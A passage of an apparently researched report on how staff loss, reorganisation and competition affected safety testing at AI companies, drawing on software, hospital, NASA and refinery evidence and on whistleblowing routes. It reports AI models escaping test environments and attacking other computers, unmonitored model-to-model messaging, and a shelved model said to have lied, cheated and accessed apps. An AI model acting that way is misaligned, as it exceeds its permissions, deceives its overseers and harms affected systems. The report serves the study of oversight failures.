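Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation on the day OpenAI released its own 37-page report. OpenAI had invited them and given them about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning, along with conversations with staff. METR praised this openness, but OpenAI had asked the groups to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on the models' behaviour. They therefore did not investigate how managers had handled the emails or the alerts in May and June.

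For that part of the story, the public has to rely on OpenAI's report and on the employees who spoke to reporters. This may change, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company later dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact. The loss of that contact could make another outside inquiry harder to run.

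The July merger of safety and research can't explain why staff missed warnings in May and June, because it happened afterwards. OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work over several teams, which might have contributed by making it harder for one team to know what another had seen. But nobody has produced evidence that this is why staff missed the warnings.

### Testing that slowed one model and stopped another

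OpenAI reacted much faster in August. On the evening of August 6, it concluded from tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, the model it planned to release next. The next day it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

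For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It moved some researchers to security, safety and alignment work, and transferred safety and alignment projects to more secure systems first. For at least a few weeks, safety staff faced less competition for resources than usual.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the tests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) tied the training pause to the Hugging Face incident, while OpenAI named both the incident and the Astra results. Without the public embarrassment in July, the same results might have led to a smaller response. The slowdown was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the warning.

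The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later that month is stronger evidence that testing still worked. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and Zeff reported that OpenAI had planned to release it within days or weeks. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Staff had to test both models in a comparable way and notice the decline, and somebody senior had to accept a bad result very close to the launch.

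OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The head of Safety Systems had announced his departure two months earlier. Testing did not fail in this case, which suggests that staff loss and reorganisation do not always cripple it.

Nobody outside the company knows which tests staff dropped, so the two stopped or delayed models don't show that testing was as good as it would have been with a stable team. The September tests looked for the kinds of behaviour that had publicly embarrassed the company in July, and a new kind of danger would have been easier to miss.

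Cancelling a release also protects only customers. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Jain seemed to recognise this when she said, as Ray reported, that OpenAI wanted its models developed safely inside the company as well as after release.

### Competition, weak tools and faster models

Causes other than staff loss explain much of what went wrong in 2026. According to 杨, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and attacked other computers. These companies have very different histories of reorganisation, so a cause they share is more likely to explain the pattern, and competition is an obvious candidate. Joshua Saxe, now at a security start-up, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast in four years and put beating its rivals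 ahead of strengthening its systems.

But OpenAI had more of these incidents than the other companies, over a dozen, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Some of the causes may therefore be specific to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who now runs a research non-profit, blamed both poor safety controls and careless training, but said other companies were not much better. The count is also an imperfect measure, because a company that tests more models or searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

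Competition and deadlines are hard to treat as alternative explanations, because competition usually causes the deadlines. The executives who wanted the tests finished quickly were presumably worried about what other companies would release. A calmer, better-organised OpenAI would have faced the same competitors, though it might have answered the two employees differently.

Weak tools are a more distinct explanation. METR and Redwood identified about 70,000 messages that the models had sent one another. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly five working weeks to read them all, and the break-in took a few days. No realistic number of extra testers could have kept watch by hand. OpenAI needed automatic monitoring, which it had but had not switched on for these tests. That was a decision about priorities and computing costs, so the failure was organisational as well as technical.

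The pace of new models may matter more than turnover. In the invented example, the team loses 12 person-months when four people leave. If everyone had stayed but the company had cut the time between releases from three months to six weeks, the team would have lost 18 person-months on each model. A company with excellent morale and no departures could therefore still test each model less thoroughly than it did a year earlier. Chen gave the faster pace of releases as a reason for the July merger.

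Of the pressures inside these companies, deadlines have the strongest evidence, because reporters saw executives cite the schedule as the reason for going ahead. Unclear responsibility has the next strongest, since OpenAI in effect admitted the problem by rewriting its rules. The evidence that staff loss affects testing is mostly indirect. It makes sense that a team without its experienced members would miss things, and judging by the arithmetic, the effect could be large. But no company or former employee appears to have publicly named a test that lapsed because the person who ran it had left.

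Robinson argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. This "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. If he is right, a full team with plenty of time would catch more problems before release, but OpenAI would still rely on accidents to discover the rest.

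## What software, hospitals and hazardous industries show about staff changes and safety

AI companies publish almost nothing that outsiders could use to compare staff turnover with the quality of testing. But software companies record who edited each piece of code and which pieces later failed, and England's health service records when nurses leave and when patients die. Studies of these records suggest that departures can do harm, but the results vary a lot between workplaces, and the best-measured effect is small.

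### Who worked on Windows Vista

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether the way Microsoft organised its engineers could predict faults in Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. The study covered 3,404 binaries (the compiled files that make up the system) and recorded which ones failed in the six months after release.

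For each file, the researchers counted the engineers who had edited it, how many of them had since left the company, and the total number of edits. They also used five measures of how the work was spread across the company. For one of these, they found the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. If that manager led a small team, one group knew the file well, but if it was a senior executive, the edits came from many groups and nobody close to the work was clearly in charge.

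The researchers used two-thirds of the files to build a statistical model from these eight measures, then used the model to predict which of the remaining files were prone to failure. They repeated this with 50 random splits. About 86% of the files the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone files (its recall). Models built from traditional measures, such as code complexity, did worse.

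Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, repeated the study on part of a large database product, predicting faults in 4,855 functions, which are much smaller units than Vista's files. Organisational measures predicted faults less accurately there than in Vista, and less accurately than a count of the bugs found before release.

| Measures used | Vista precision | Vista recall | Database precision | Database recall |
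|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |

Periods in which engineers repeatedly changed the same code predicted defects in Windows Vista better than organisational structure did. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) reported precision and recall well above 90% using these periods.

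A good prediction also doesn't show that the structure caused the faults. A difficult file probably attracts many engineers and many edits, and it may fail because it is difficult. Giving it to a single team would not make it easier. Caglayan and colleagues noted that the numbers of engineers and edits arguably measure how much the code changed rather than how the company was organised. The prediction is still useful to a manager who only wants to know which files to test most thoroughly.

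Neither study provides much evidence about departures. Nagappan and colleagues combined the count of former engineers with seven other measures and did not publish each measure's weight. The database study couldn't test the count of former engineers because no developer left during the period it covered.

But the Vista study shows how few people may know a piece of work. On average, 31 engineers worked on each file carried over from older releases, and only two of them had changed the same file for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista. Their departure would have removed about 6% of the file's engineers, but all of those who had worked on its previous version.

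### When departures go with more faults, and when they don't

Audris Mockus studied departures more directly in 2010, using a large software project at the telecoms company Avaya. Customers were more likely to report faults in code when people working on it had recently left. New staff made no apparent difference, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, noted that the code's technical complexity mattered most, but Mockus's measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

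Later studies did not find the same pattern. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's approach to Google's Chrome browser. After controlling for the number of people who shared each part of the code, they unexpectedly found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer faults.

In the same year, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues examined five open-source projects in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* and found the reverse of Mockus's result. Parts of the software where newcomers had been active tended to need more bug fixes, while the activity of people who then left had no clear relationship with fixes. However, people come and go constantly in such projects, and at any time at least 80% of the developers had either just arrived or were about to leave.

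Departures apparently did more harm at Avaya than at Chrome. Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing when Mockus studied it, while Chrome's team was growing quickly. Departures may do more harm in a shrinking organisation because the people who remain have less time to take over the work. The successors' experience is a less likely explanation, because Avaya's were more experienced. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021) describes a study in which 81% of the developers who took over abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, compared with 54% at Chrome.

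Evidence from two companies can't settle whether the explanation is right. But if it is, an AI safety team that loses three people during layoffs is in more danger than one that loses three while hiring, even if both have the same turnover.

### Nurses, doctors and deaths in England

Hospital records give a much clearer measure of harm. In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024) combined nine years of payroll and patient records from all 148 acute trusts, the public bodies that run England's general hospitals. The records covered 236,000 nurses and 41,800 senior doctors. In an average month, 2.35% of a trust's nurses left for another public hospital or stopped working in public hospitals.

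More patients died after months in which unusually many nurses left. When a typical trust lost about 20 more nurses than usual in a month (one standard deviation), 35 more patients per 100,000 admissions died within 30 days of admission, a 1.3% increase on the average death rate of 2.69%. When it lost about seven more senior doctors than usual (also one standard deviation), 14 more patients died per 100,000 admissions, a 0.5% increase. In both professions, each extra departure was associated with about two more deaths per 100,000 admissions.

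The paper also gives a much larger figure for nurses, 8.89%, but this appears to be a mistake. The calculation treats 239 extra deaths a month nationwide as 239 deaths per 100,000 admissions.

A badly run hospital might have both high nurse turnover and more patient deaths without one causing the other. The researchers therefore compared each trust only with itself in the same financial year. Poor managers or a year-long budget crisis would be present in both a trust's high-turnover and low-turnover months, so they could not explain a difference in deaths between those months. The researchers also adjusted for the season, for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for the number of staff the trust employed. Adjusting for staff numbers helps to separate the effect of turnover from that of a staff shortage.

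They also compared departures in one month with deaths among patients admitted the next month, which makes it less likely that a run of deaths had driven the staff away. When they used average turnover over the previous nine months, the link with deaths almost doubled, so some of the harm may take months to build up. Over twelve months, however, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

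These methods can't rule out a problem that affects one hospital for a few weeks, such as a disease outbreak that exhausts the nurses and kills more patients at the same time. Deaths were lower when more of the senior trainee doctors moved on, which suggests that something of this kind may remain in the data. Moscelli and colleagues suggested that this was because teaching hospitals have more trainees and better facilities, but comparing each trust with itself should already have removed most of that advantage. They describe their results only as associations.

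The study found no link between turnover and deaths among patients with planned admissions. But only 0.47% of these patients died, so the study could easily have missed a relative increase as large as the 1.3% it found overall.

Even if turnover caused all of the extra deaths, the effect in any one hospital would be too small for its staff to notice, and detecting it took data on millions of patients. But 20 nurses are only about 1% of a typical trust's nurses, while an AI safety team can lose a third of its members in a few months. The hospital figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a loss that large.

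### Columbia and Texas City

Accident investigators have no comparison group, but they can trace a failure through an organisation in far more detail than studies that have one. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

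Money and deadlines were part of the problem. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, according to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the same Columbia Accident Investigation Board report. NASA had cut the workforce and outsourced some safety oversight but kept up a demanding launch schedule. Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date.

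NASA then lost some of its expertise in a reorganisation. In 1996 it began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced people moved into management, and NASA dropped tens of thousands of compulsory inspections. An advisory panel reviewed the contract that November and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, reviewers warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel may have been right about what it could see in 1996, because lost expertise can take years to affect safety.

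NASA's safety staff also lacked authority. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over the whole agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990, Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was still a problem in 2003. A task force had noted in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety group with the power to halt a critical part of a mission.

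During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers studied the foam strike. The accident investigation board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise. But the team's remit was vague, and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2026, when different people noticed signs of the Hugging Face incident but none had a clear duty to stop the tests.

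NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity after an alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This rule could fail in practice too. The best test will be whether a junior employee uses it shortly before a launch and keeps their standing in the company.

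The US Chemical Safety Board reached similar conclusions in its 2007 report on BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. The board blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep up production, including a target to cut fixed costs by 25% after BP merged with the oil company Amoco. The refinery had reduced its central training staff from 28 people to eight, and one operator was running the controls for three units on the day of the explosion. BP had also been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which is a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

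Both investigations started from a disaster and worked backwards, which makes every earlier budget cut look like a warning. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, many of them under the conditions the board later criticised, so these conditions do not make an accident likely on any particular flight. They can persist for years because nothing goes wrong, and the board listed NASA's reliance on past success among the causes of the accident.

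The Columbia board made 29 recommendations, including an independent engineering authority, FlightGlobal's Warwick reported at the time. The Chemical Safety Board addressed reorganisations more directly, recommending that US regulators require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts at hazardous plants before going ahead with them.

### Britain's rules for reorganising a dangerous site

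Britain already requires something like this of its nuclear operators. Condition 36 of every nuclear site licence obliges the operator to keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. The operator has to grade each proposed change by how much it matters for safety and justify it in writing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can ask to see the justification and can order the operator to halt the change. Operators assess changes using a "nuclear baseline", a list of the posts and skills the site needs to stay safe.

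Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published guidance in 2003 for chemical works and other sites where a major accident could happen. The guidance is less binding than a licence condition, although the law requires these sites to manage changes safely. It advises companies to plan a reorganisation carefully, assess its risks, and monitor it afterwards. It distinguishes the risks of the new structure from those of the transition, since people may make mistakes while they learn new jobs even if the new arrangement is better.

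### Assessing an imaginary merger

Suppose an AI company wants to merge its ten-person evaluation team into the research group that trains its models. The merger would happen on 1 March, six weeks before the release of a new model. The company would cut the post of head of evaluation and move two testers, one of them a biologist, to a product team.

The company first grades the change. The team's results help to decide whether a model is safe to release, so the merger gets the highest grade, and someone from outside both groups has to review the assessment. The assessors then list what the team does, who does it now, and who would do it after the merger. A shortened version might look like this:

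| Task | Now | Under the plan | Change the assessors want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons | Two biologists | One biologist | Keep both until a third person has run the tests alone |
| Answer alerts at night | Six people take turns | Four people take turns | Train two researchers before the merger |
| Get chips for tests | The team has its own budget | The team asks the research group | Reserve a fixed amount for tests |
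| Report a failed test | Head of evaluation tells the chief executive | A research manager decides whom to tell | Give a named tester direct access to the board |
| Let a paused test restart | Head of evaluation decides | Nobody has the job | Name a person and a deputy |

The missing name in the last row may be the most dangerous gap, and filling it takes almost no effort. Covering the night alerts is harder. Six people rotating weekly are each on call for about nine weeks a year, but with four people that rises to 13 weeks, which might lead another tester to resign.

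The assessors should also rehearse an emergency, once with the present team and once with the planned one. In the scenario, a model under test starts connecting to computers outside the company at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. The assessors ask who would receive the alert, whether that person could cut the model off, and whom they would phone if they were unsure. If the present team can stop the model in ten minutes and the planned team can't agree on who is allowed to, the company isn't ready for the merger.

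The timing is another risk, because testers would be learning new systems and getting to know a new manager during their busiest weeks. Moving the merger to late April would avoid this with few drawbacks. The assessors should also count the benefits, because testers who work beside the researchers may hear about problems earlier. In this example, the assessors would probably recommend merging the teams after the release, with the changes in the table.

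The company would decide in advance what would make it stop, such as the resignation of the remaining biologist. It would check the results after three, six and twelve months. NASA's experience with its 1996 contract suggests that a single review at the start is not enough.

An assessment like this can easily become a formality, especially if the executive who wants the merger also chooses the assessors. The Columbia board criticized NASA for letting detailed procedures replace independent checks, which produced huge amounts of data but little effective communication. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can stop the change. An AI company that adopted the method voluntarily would need someone else who could block a change, such as a committee of its board, and that committee would need its own source of information about the team.

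### Why AI is harder to assess

A nuclear operator can list the jobs a reactor needs because engineers have run reactors for decades, but AI companies are still finding out which tests they need. OpenAI did not monitor all of its evaluations before the summer of 2026 because it thought the greater risks lay elsewhere. If it had drawn up a list of essential safety tasks that spring, it would probably have left out this monitoring, the task that mattered most in July. An assessment can protect the safety work a company already does, but it is much less likely to reveal work nobody has thought of.

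AI also changes much faster. A tester's knowledge of last year's model may soon be out of date, so losing that tester could do less harm than losing an engineer who knows a 30-year-old plant. But testers who get a new model every few months have little time to write down what they know. It isn't clear which effect is larger. A review that took half a year would be useless to a company that might reorganise twice in that time, so an AI version would have to take days or weeks.

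The most serious difference is probably that AI companies have no count of harm. Hospitals count deaths and Microsoft counted failures, but a dangerous ability that testers miss may never cause visible damage, or may cause it a year later when someone else is using the model. There are also very few companies to compare. Moscelli and colleagues had 14,768 monthly observations of hospital trusts, whereas five AI companies would produce only 180 in three years, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in English hospitals.

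Companies could still record measures that are likely to matter for safety, such as how many planned tests they finish before each release, how long staff take to answer an alert, and how many people can run each test without help. These figures would be easy to collect and could show a decline within months of a reorganisation. They could also mislead managers, as BP's injury rate did, if a team planned fewer tests so that it could finish them all.

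## How internal concerns become public

A tester at an AI company who discovers that colleagues cut a hacking evaluation short to meet a launch date can keep quiet, tell someone who could order a rerun, resign, or tell an outsider. If a manager reruns the test that afternoon, the public will probably never hear about it. Most cases that become public therefore involve a company that made a mistake and then, at least in the employee's view, handled it badly.

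### Silence, voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company, political party or state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to improve it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first. Voice tends to work best when managers know that the person complaining could leave but hasn't yet.

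Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries, leaving those who complained less. Similarly, if safety researchers resign over poor testing, the colleagues who remain are probably less bothered by it on average.

Hirschman also pointed out that people can't completely leave some organisations. Parents can move their child out of a bad state school, but they still have to live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a lab may cause a catastrophe can't escape that danger by changing jobs. Hirschman expected such people to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside. Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was a mild version of this. He said in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he had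 already told executives and the board what gaps he saw in the company's preparations, and he left to work on AI policy independently of the industry.

Many employees neither speak up nor leave. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why workforces keep quiet about problems everyone knows exist. They blamed managers who fear criticism and assume that staff are selfish, that managers know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to report bad news. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless, dangerous or both.

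That paper offered a theory but no new data. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, and about 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most often because they feared others would think badly of them.

Companies need different remedies for the belief that speaking up is dangerous and the belief that it is useless. A ban on retaliation makes speaking up less dangerous, but it doesn't make managers act on what they hear. The two OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored tests in 2026, and the tests went ahead even though the executives had the power to stop them. A colleague who watched this might have concluded that warnings were useless, even if nobody punished the two employees.

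Silence also makes it hard to judge a team by the number of problems it reports. Amy Edmondson found this in a 1996 study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. The units whose staff rated their leaders most highly had more recorded medication errors, though she had expected well-led teams to make fewer. A researcher who didn't know these results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses discussed mistakes openly in the units with many recorded errors, while in some of the others they feared blame.

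Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably recording more of their errors rather than making more. For example, a unit that makes 20 errors a month and records 80% of them will show 16, while a unit that makes 40 and records 25% will show only 10. However, the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had made.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through internal hotlines and similar systems. Companies whose staff used these systems heavily later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, and about 20% less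 paid in settlements.

This is fairly strong evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because managers who encourage reports may run their companies better in other ways. An AI lab whose staff argue openly on internal message boards may be healthier than a quiet one, even though those arguments give reporters more to write about.

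### Seven ways out of a company

Employees' concerns reach the public by several routes, which differ in how much they can prove and how much risk they carry.

| Route | What it can show | Whom it exposes | How it reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked document or recording | What managers decided or said, in their own words | The leaker, if the company traces the copy | A reporter checks it and publishes parts |
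| Internal post or petition | What staff object to, and how many will sign | Authors and signers, to their managers | A colleague passes on a copy |
| Anonymous forum | Rumours and the mood of some staff | The author, if details give them away | Outsiders can often read it at once |
| Resignation statement | One person's reasons for leaving | The author | The author publishes it |
| Open letter | Demands that several people share | The signers who give their names | Organisers publish it or give it to the press |
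| Complaint to a regulator | Possible law-breaking, with evidence | The complainant, often only to the regulator | Through a politician, a leak or an official case, if at all |
| Court exhibit | What people wrote at the time | Anyone whose messages are relevant | A party files it and the judge lets the public see it |

One disclosure can involve several of these routes. Tijmen Blankevoort posted his 2025 essay about Meta internally as a resignation statement, and it became public when a reporter obtained it.

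### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The leak with the clearest results came from Meta. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up false information about a public figure if they said the information was untrue.

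According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. A former employee's memory of a meeting would have been much weaker evidence of this. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so readers didn't have to trust an unnamed source. Reuters did not say who had supplied it, and outsiders can't tell whether that person had first tried to get the rules changed from inside.

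The document was also limited as evidence. It described what was acceptable, which it noted wasn't necessarily ideal, but it couldn't show how often the chatbots talked to children in this way.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies. If he is right, several departments approved rules that contradicted Meta's own policy, which is a serious failure of review and would count as dysfunction. Otherwise, Meta meant to allow the conversations and changed its mind when a reporter asked about them. That would be a bad decision by an organisation that was working as intended, and either explanation would be weak evidence about morale.

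Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The day after the article appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and later that month 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. In September the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, about how their chatbots affect children. Parents had already sued over children's suicides, so the leak was probably only one reason for the inquiry.

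Leaked recordings can preserve anger or an awkward silence that a document leaves out. The outburst during Meta's livestream in June 2026, for example, would have been much easier to dismiss as gossip without a recording. But a short clip can leave out what people said a minute earlier.

### Petitions and anonymous posts

A petition such as the one against Meta's tracking software shows the minimum number of people who are unhappy. Because managers can see who signed, signing is a risk, which makes each signature stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint.

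Internal concerns can also become public through anonymous forums. On Blind, a site for gossip about employers, people register with a work email address and post under an invented name. In January 2025, a Blind user wrote that Meta's generative AI group was in a panic because DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had built a better model for far less money. Days later, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's work.

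The report supported the claim that Meta was alarmed, though it didn't confirm everything in the post. Nobody has produced similar support for the anonymous claim that Meta's leaders suggested training Llama 4 on test questions. When the posts appeared, an outsider would have found it hard to tell which one to believe. Such posts are most useful to reporters, who can look for a document or a second witness.

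### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They wrote that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments can oversee them properly.

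The signers said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from making their concerns public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. An employee could think a model was dangerously undertested without being able to name a law that the company had broken.

They asked companies to make four promises, according to the text VentureBeat printed. Companies would not use contracts or the threat of losing shares to prevent criticism about risks. They would let staff raise concerns about risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

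The last of these is the most contentious. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge a risk, or publish details that helped someone misuse a model. The signers partly allowed for this by accepting that staff should use a proper anonymous channel first, once one existed. But they didn't say who would decide whether a channel was good enough.

The list of names also shows that few current employees felt able to speak openly. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two former employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer to give his name while still working at one of the companies. Readers had to trust the organisers that the six anonymous signers were real.

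Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for offering few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, made only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. After the article appeared, however, it partly confirmed the allegation, telling the Times that it had tried out an early version of the model in Bing before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

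Platformer also suggested that the letter might lack detail because of the agreements its signers were complaining about. This is plausible, but the letter is hard to assess because it could be just as vague if the signers had nothing worse to report. It is good evidence that some staff distrusted OpenAI's internal channels, but it offers little evidence about any particular safety test.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down the automation of AI development. The signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. That is 100 times as many people as in 2024, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing, because the later signers wanted a change across the industry. Center for AI Safety's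 *AISN #78* described this change as controlling the pace of AI development, which an employee can support while being content with their own manager.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator can demand documents that an employee could never safely copy, but the public may learn little from a complaint. In July 2024, for instance, whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asking it to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting the commission. The letter became public because Senator Charles Grassley's office gave it to reporters. The commission often neither confirms nor denies that it is investigating a company, so a lack of news could mean that it found nothing, is still investigating or never started.

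Lawsuits can reveal much more, although plaintiffs have their own aims. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Before a trial, American courts let each side demand relevant messages from the other and question witnesses under oath, and some of this material becomes public when lawyers file it.

Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in October 2025. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Sam Altman for the independent members of OpenAI's board before they fired Altman in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining other executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman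 would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

Sutskever's testimony is unusually direct evidence of distrust at the top of OpenAI, because it shows that one of the company's most senior people didn't think ordinary channels were safe. The accusations in the memo are less certain. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of the stories with the people involved. He told the lawyers that the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

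Outsiders also had to wait about two years to read an account of the memo. By then Sutskever and Murati had left, and OpenAI had replaced most of its board. Court exhibits are therefore much more useful for studying a crisis afterward than for warning people while it is happening.

Lawsuits expose people who never chose to disclose anything. Greg Brockman's private journal entries about OpenAI's future became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lawyers on both sides select the passages that help their client, so even genuine documents can give a misleading picture of what people mostly talked about. The case was about who should control OpenAI and what its founders had promised, so most of the material contains little about how well the company tested its models.

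### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, both resigned on 9 February 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson published an essay in October about leaving OpenAI. Their complaints have little in common, although news coverage often grouped such people as safety whistleblowers.

As a rough test, a complaint is not evidence of dysfunction if it would still apply at a well-run company. For example, someone who thinks no one knows how to control superhuman AI may be right, but they would still think so if their employer had excellent managers, good morale and plenty of testers.

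Coxon's announcement was mostly a warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the early stages of training models, also criticised both former employers. Staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, Coxon wrote, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon's complaint was that the safety work at both companies couldn't withstand the pressure to compete. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Coxon didn't call this work fake.

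Asked directly in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon reported seeing no case in which Anthropic had compromised safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would later because people who are racing "have to cut corners". Coxon also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify going ahead. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what the remark can show about its culture.

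Two more senior colleagues backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Their support makes it much more likely that Coxon described colleagues' beliefs accurately, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test. Both wrote under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic's staff are fairly free to speak about general risks.

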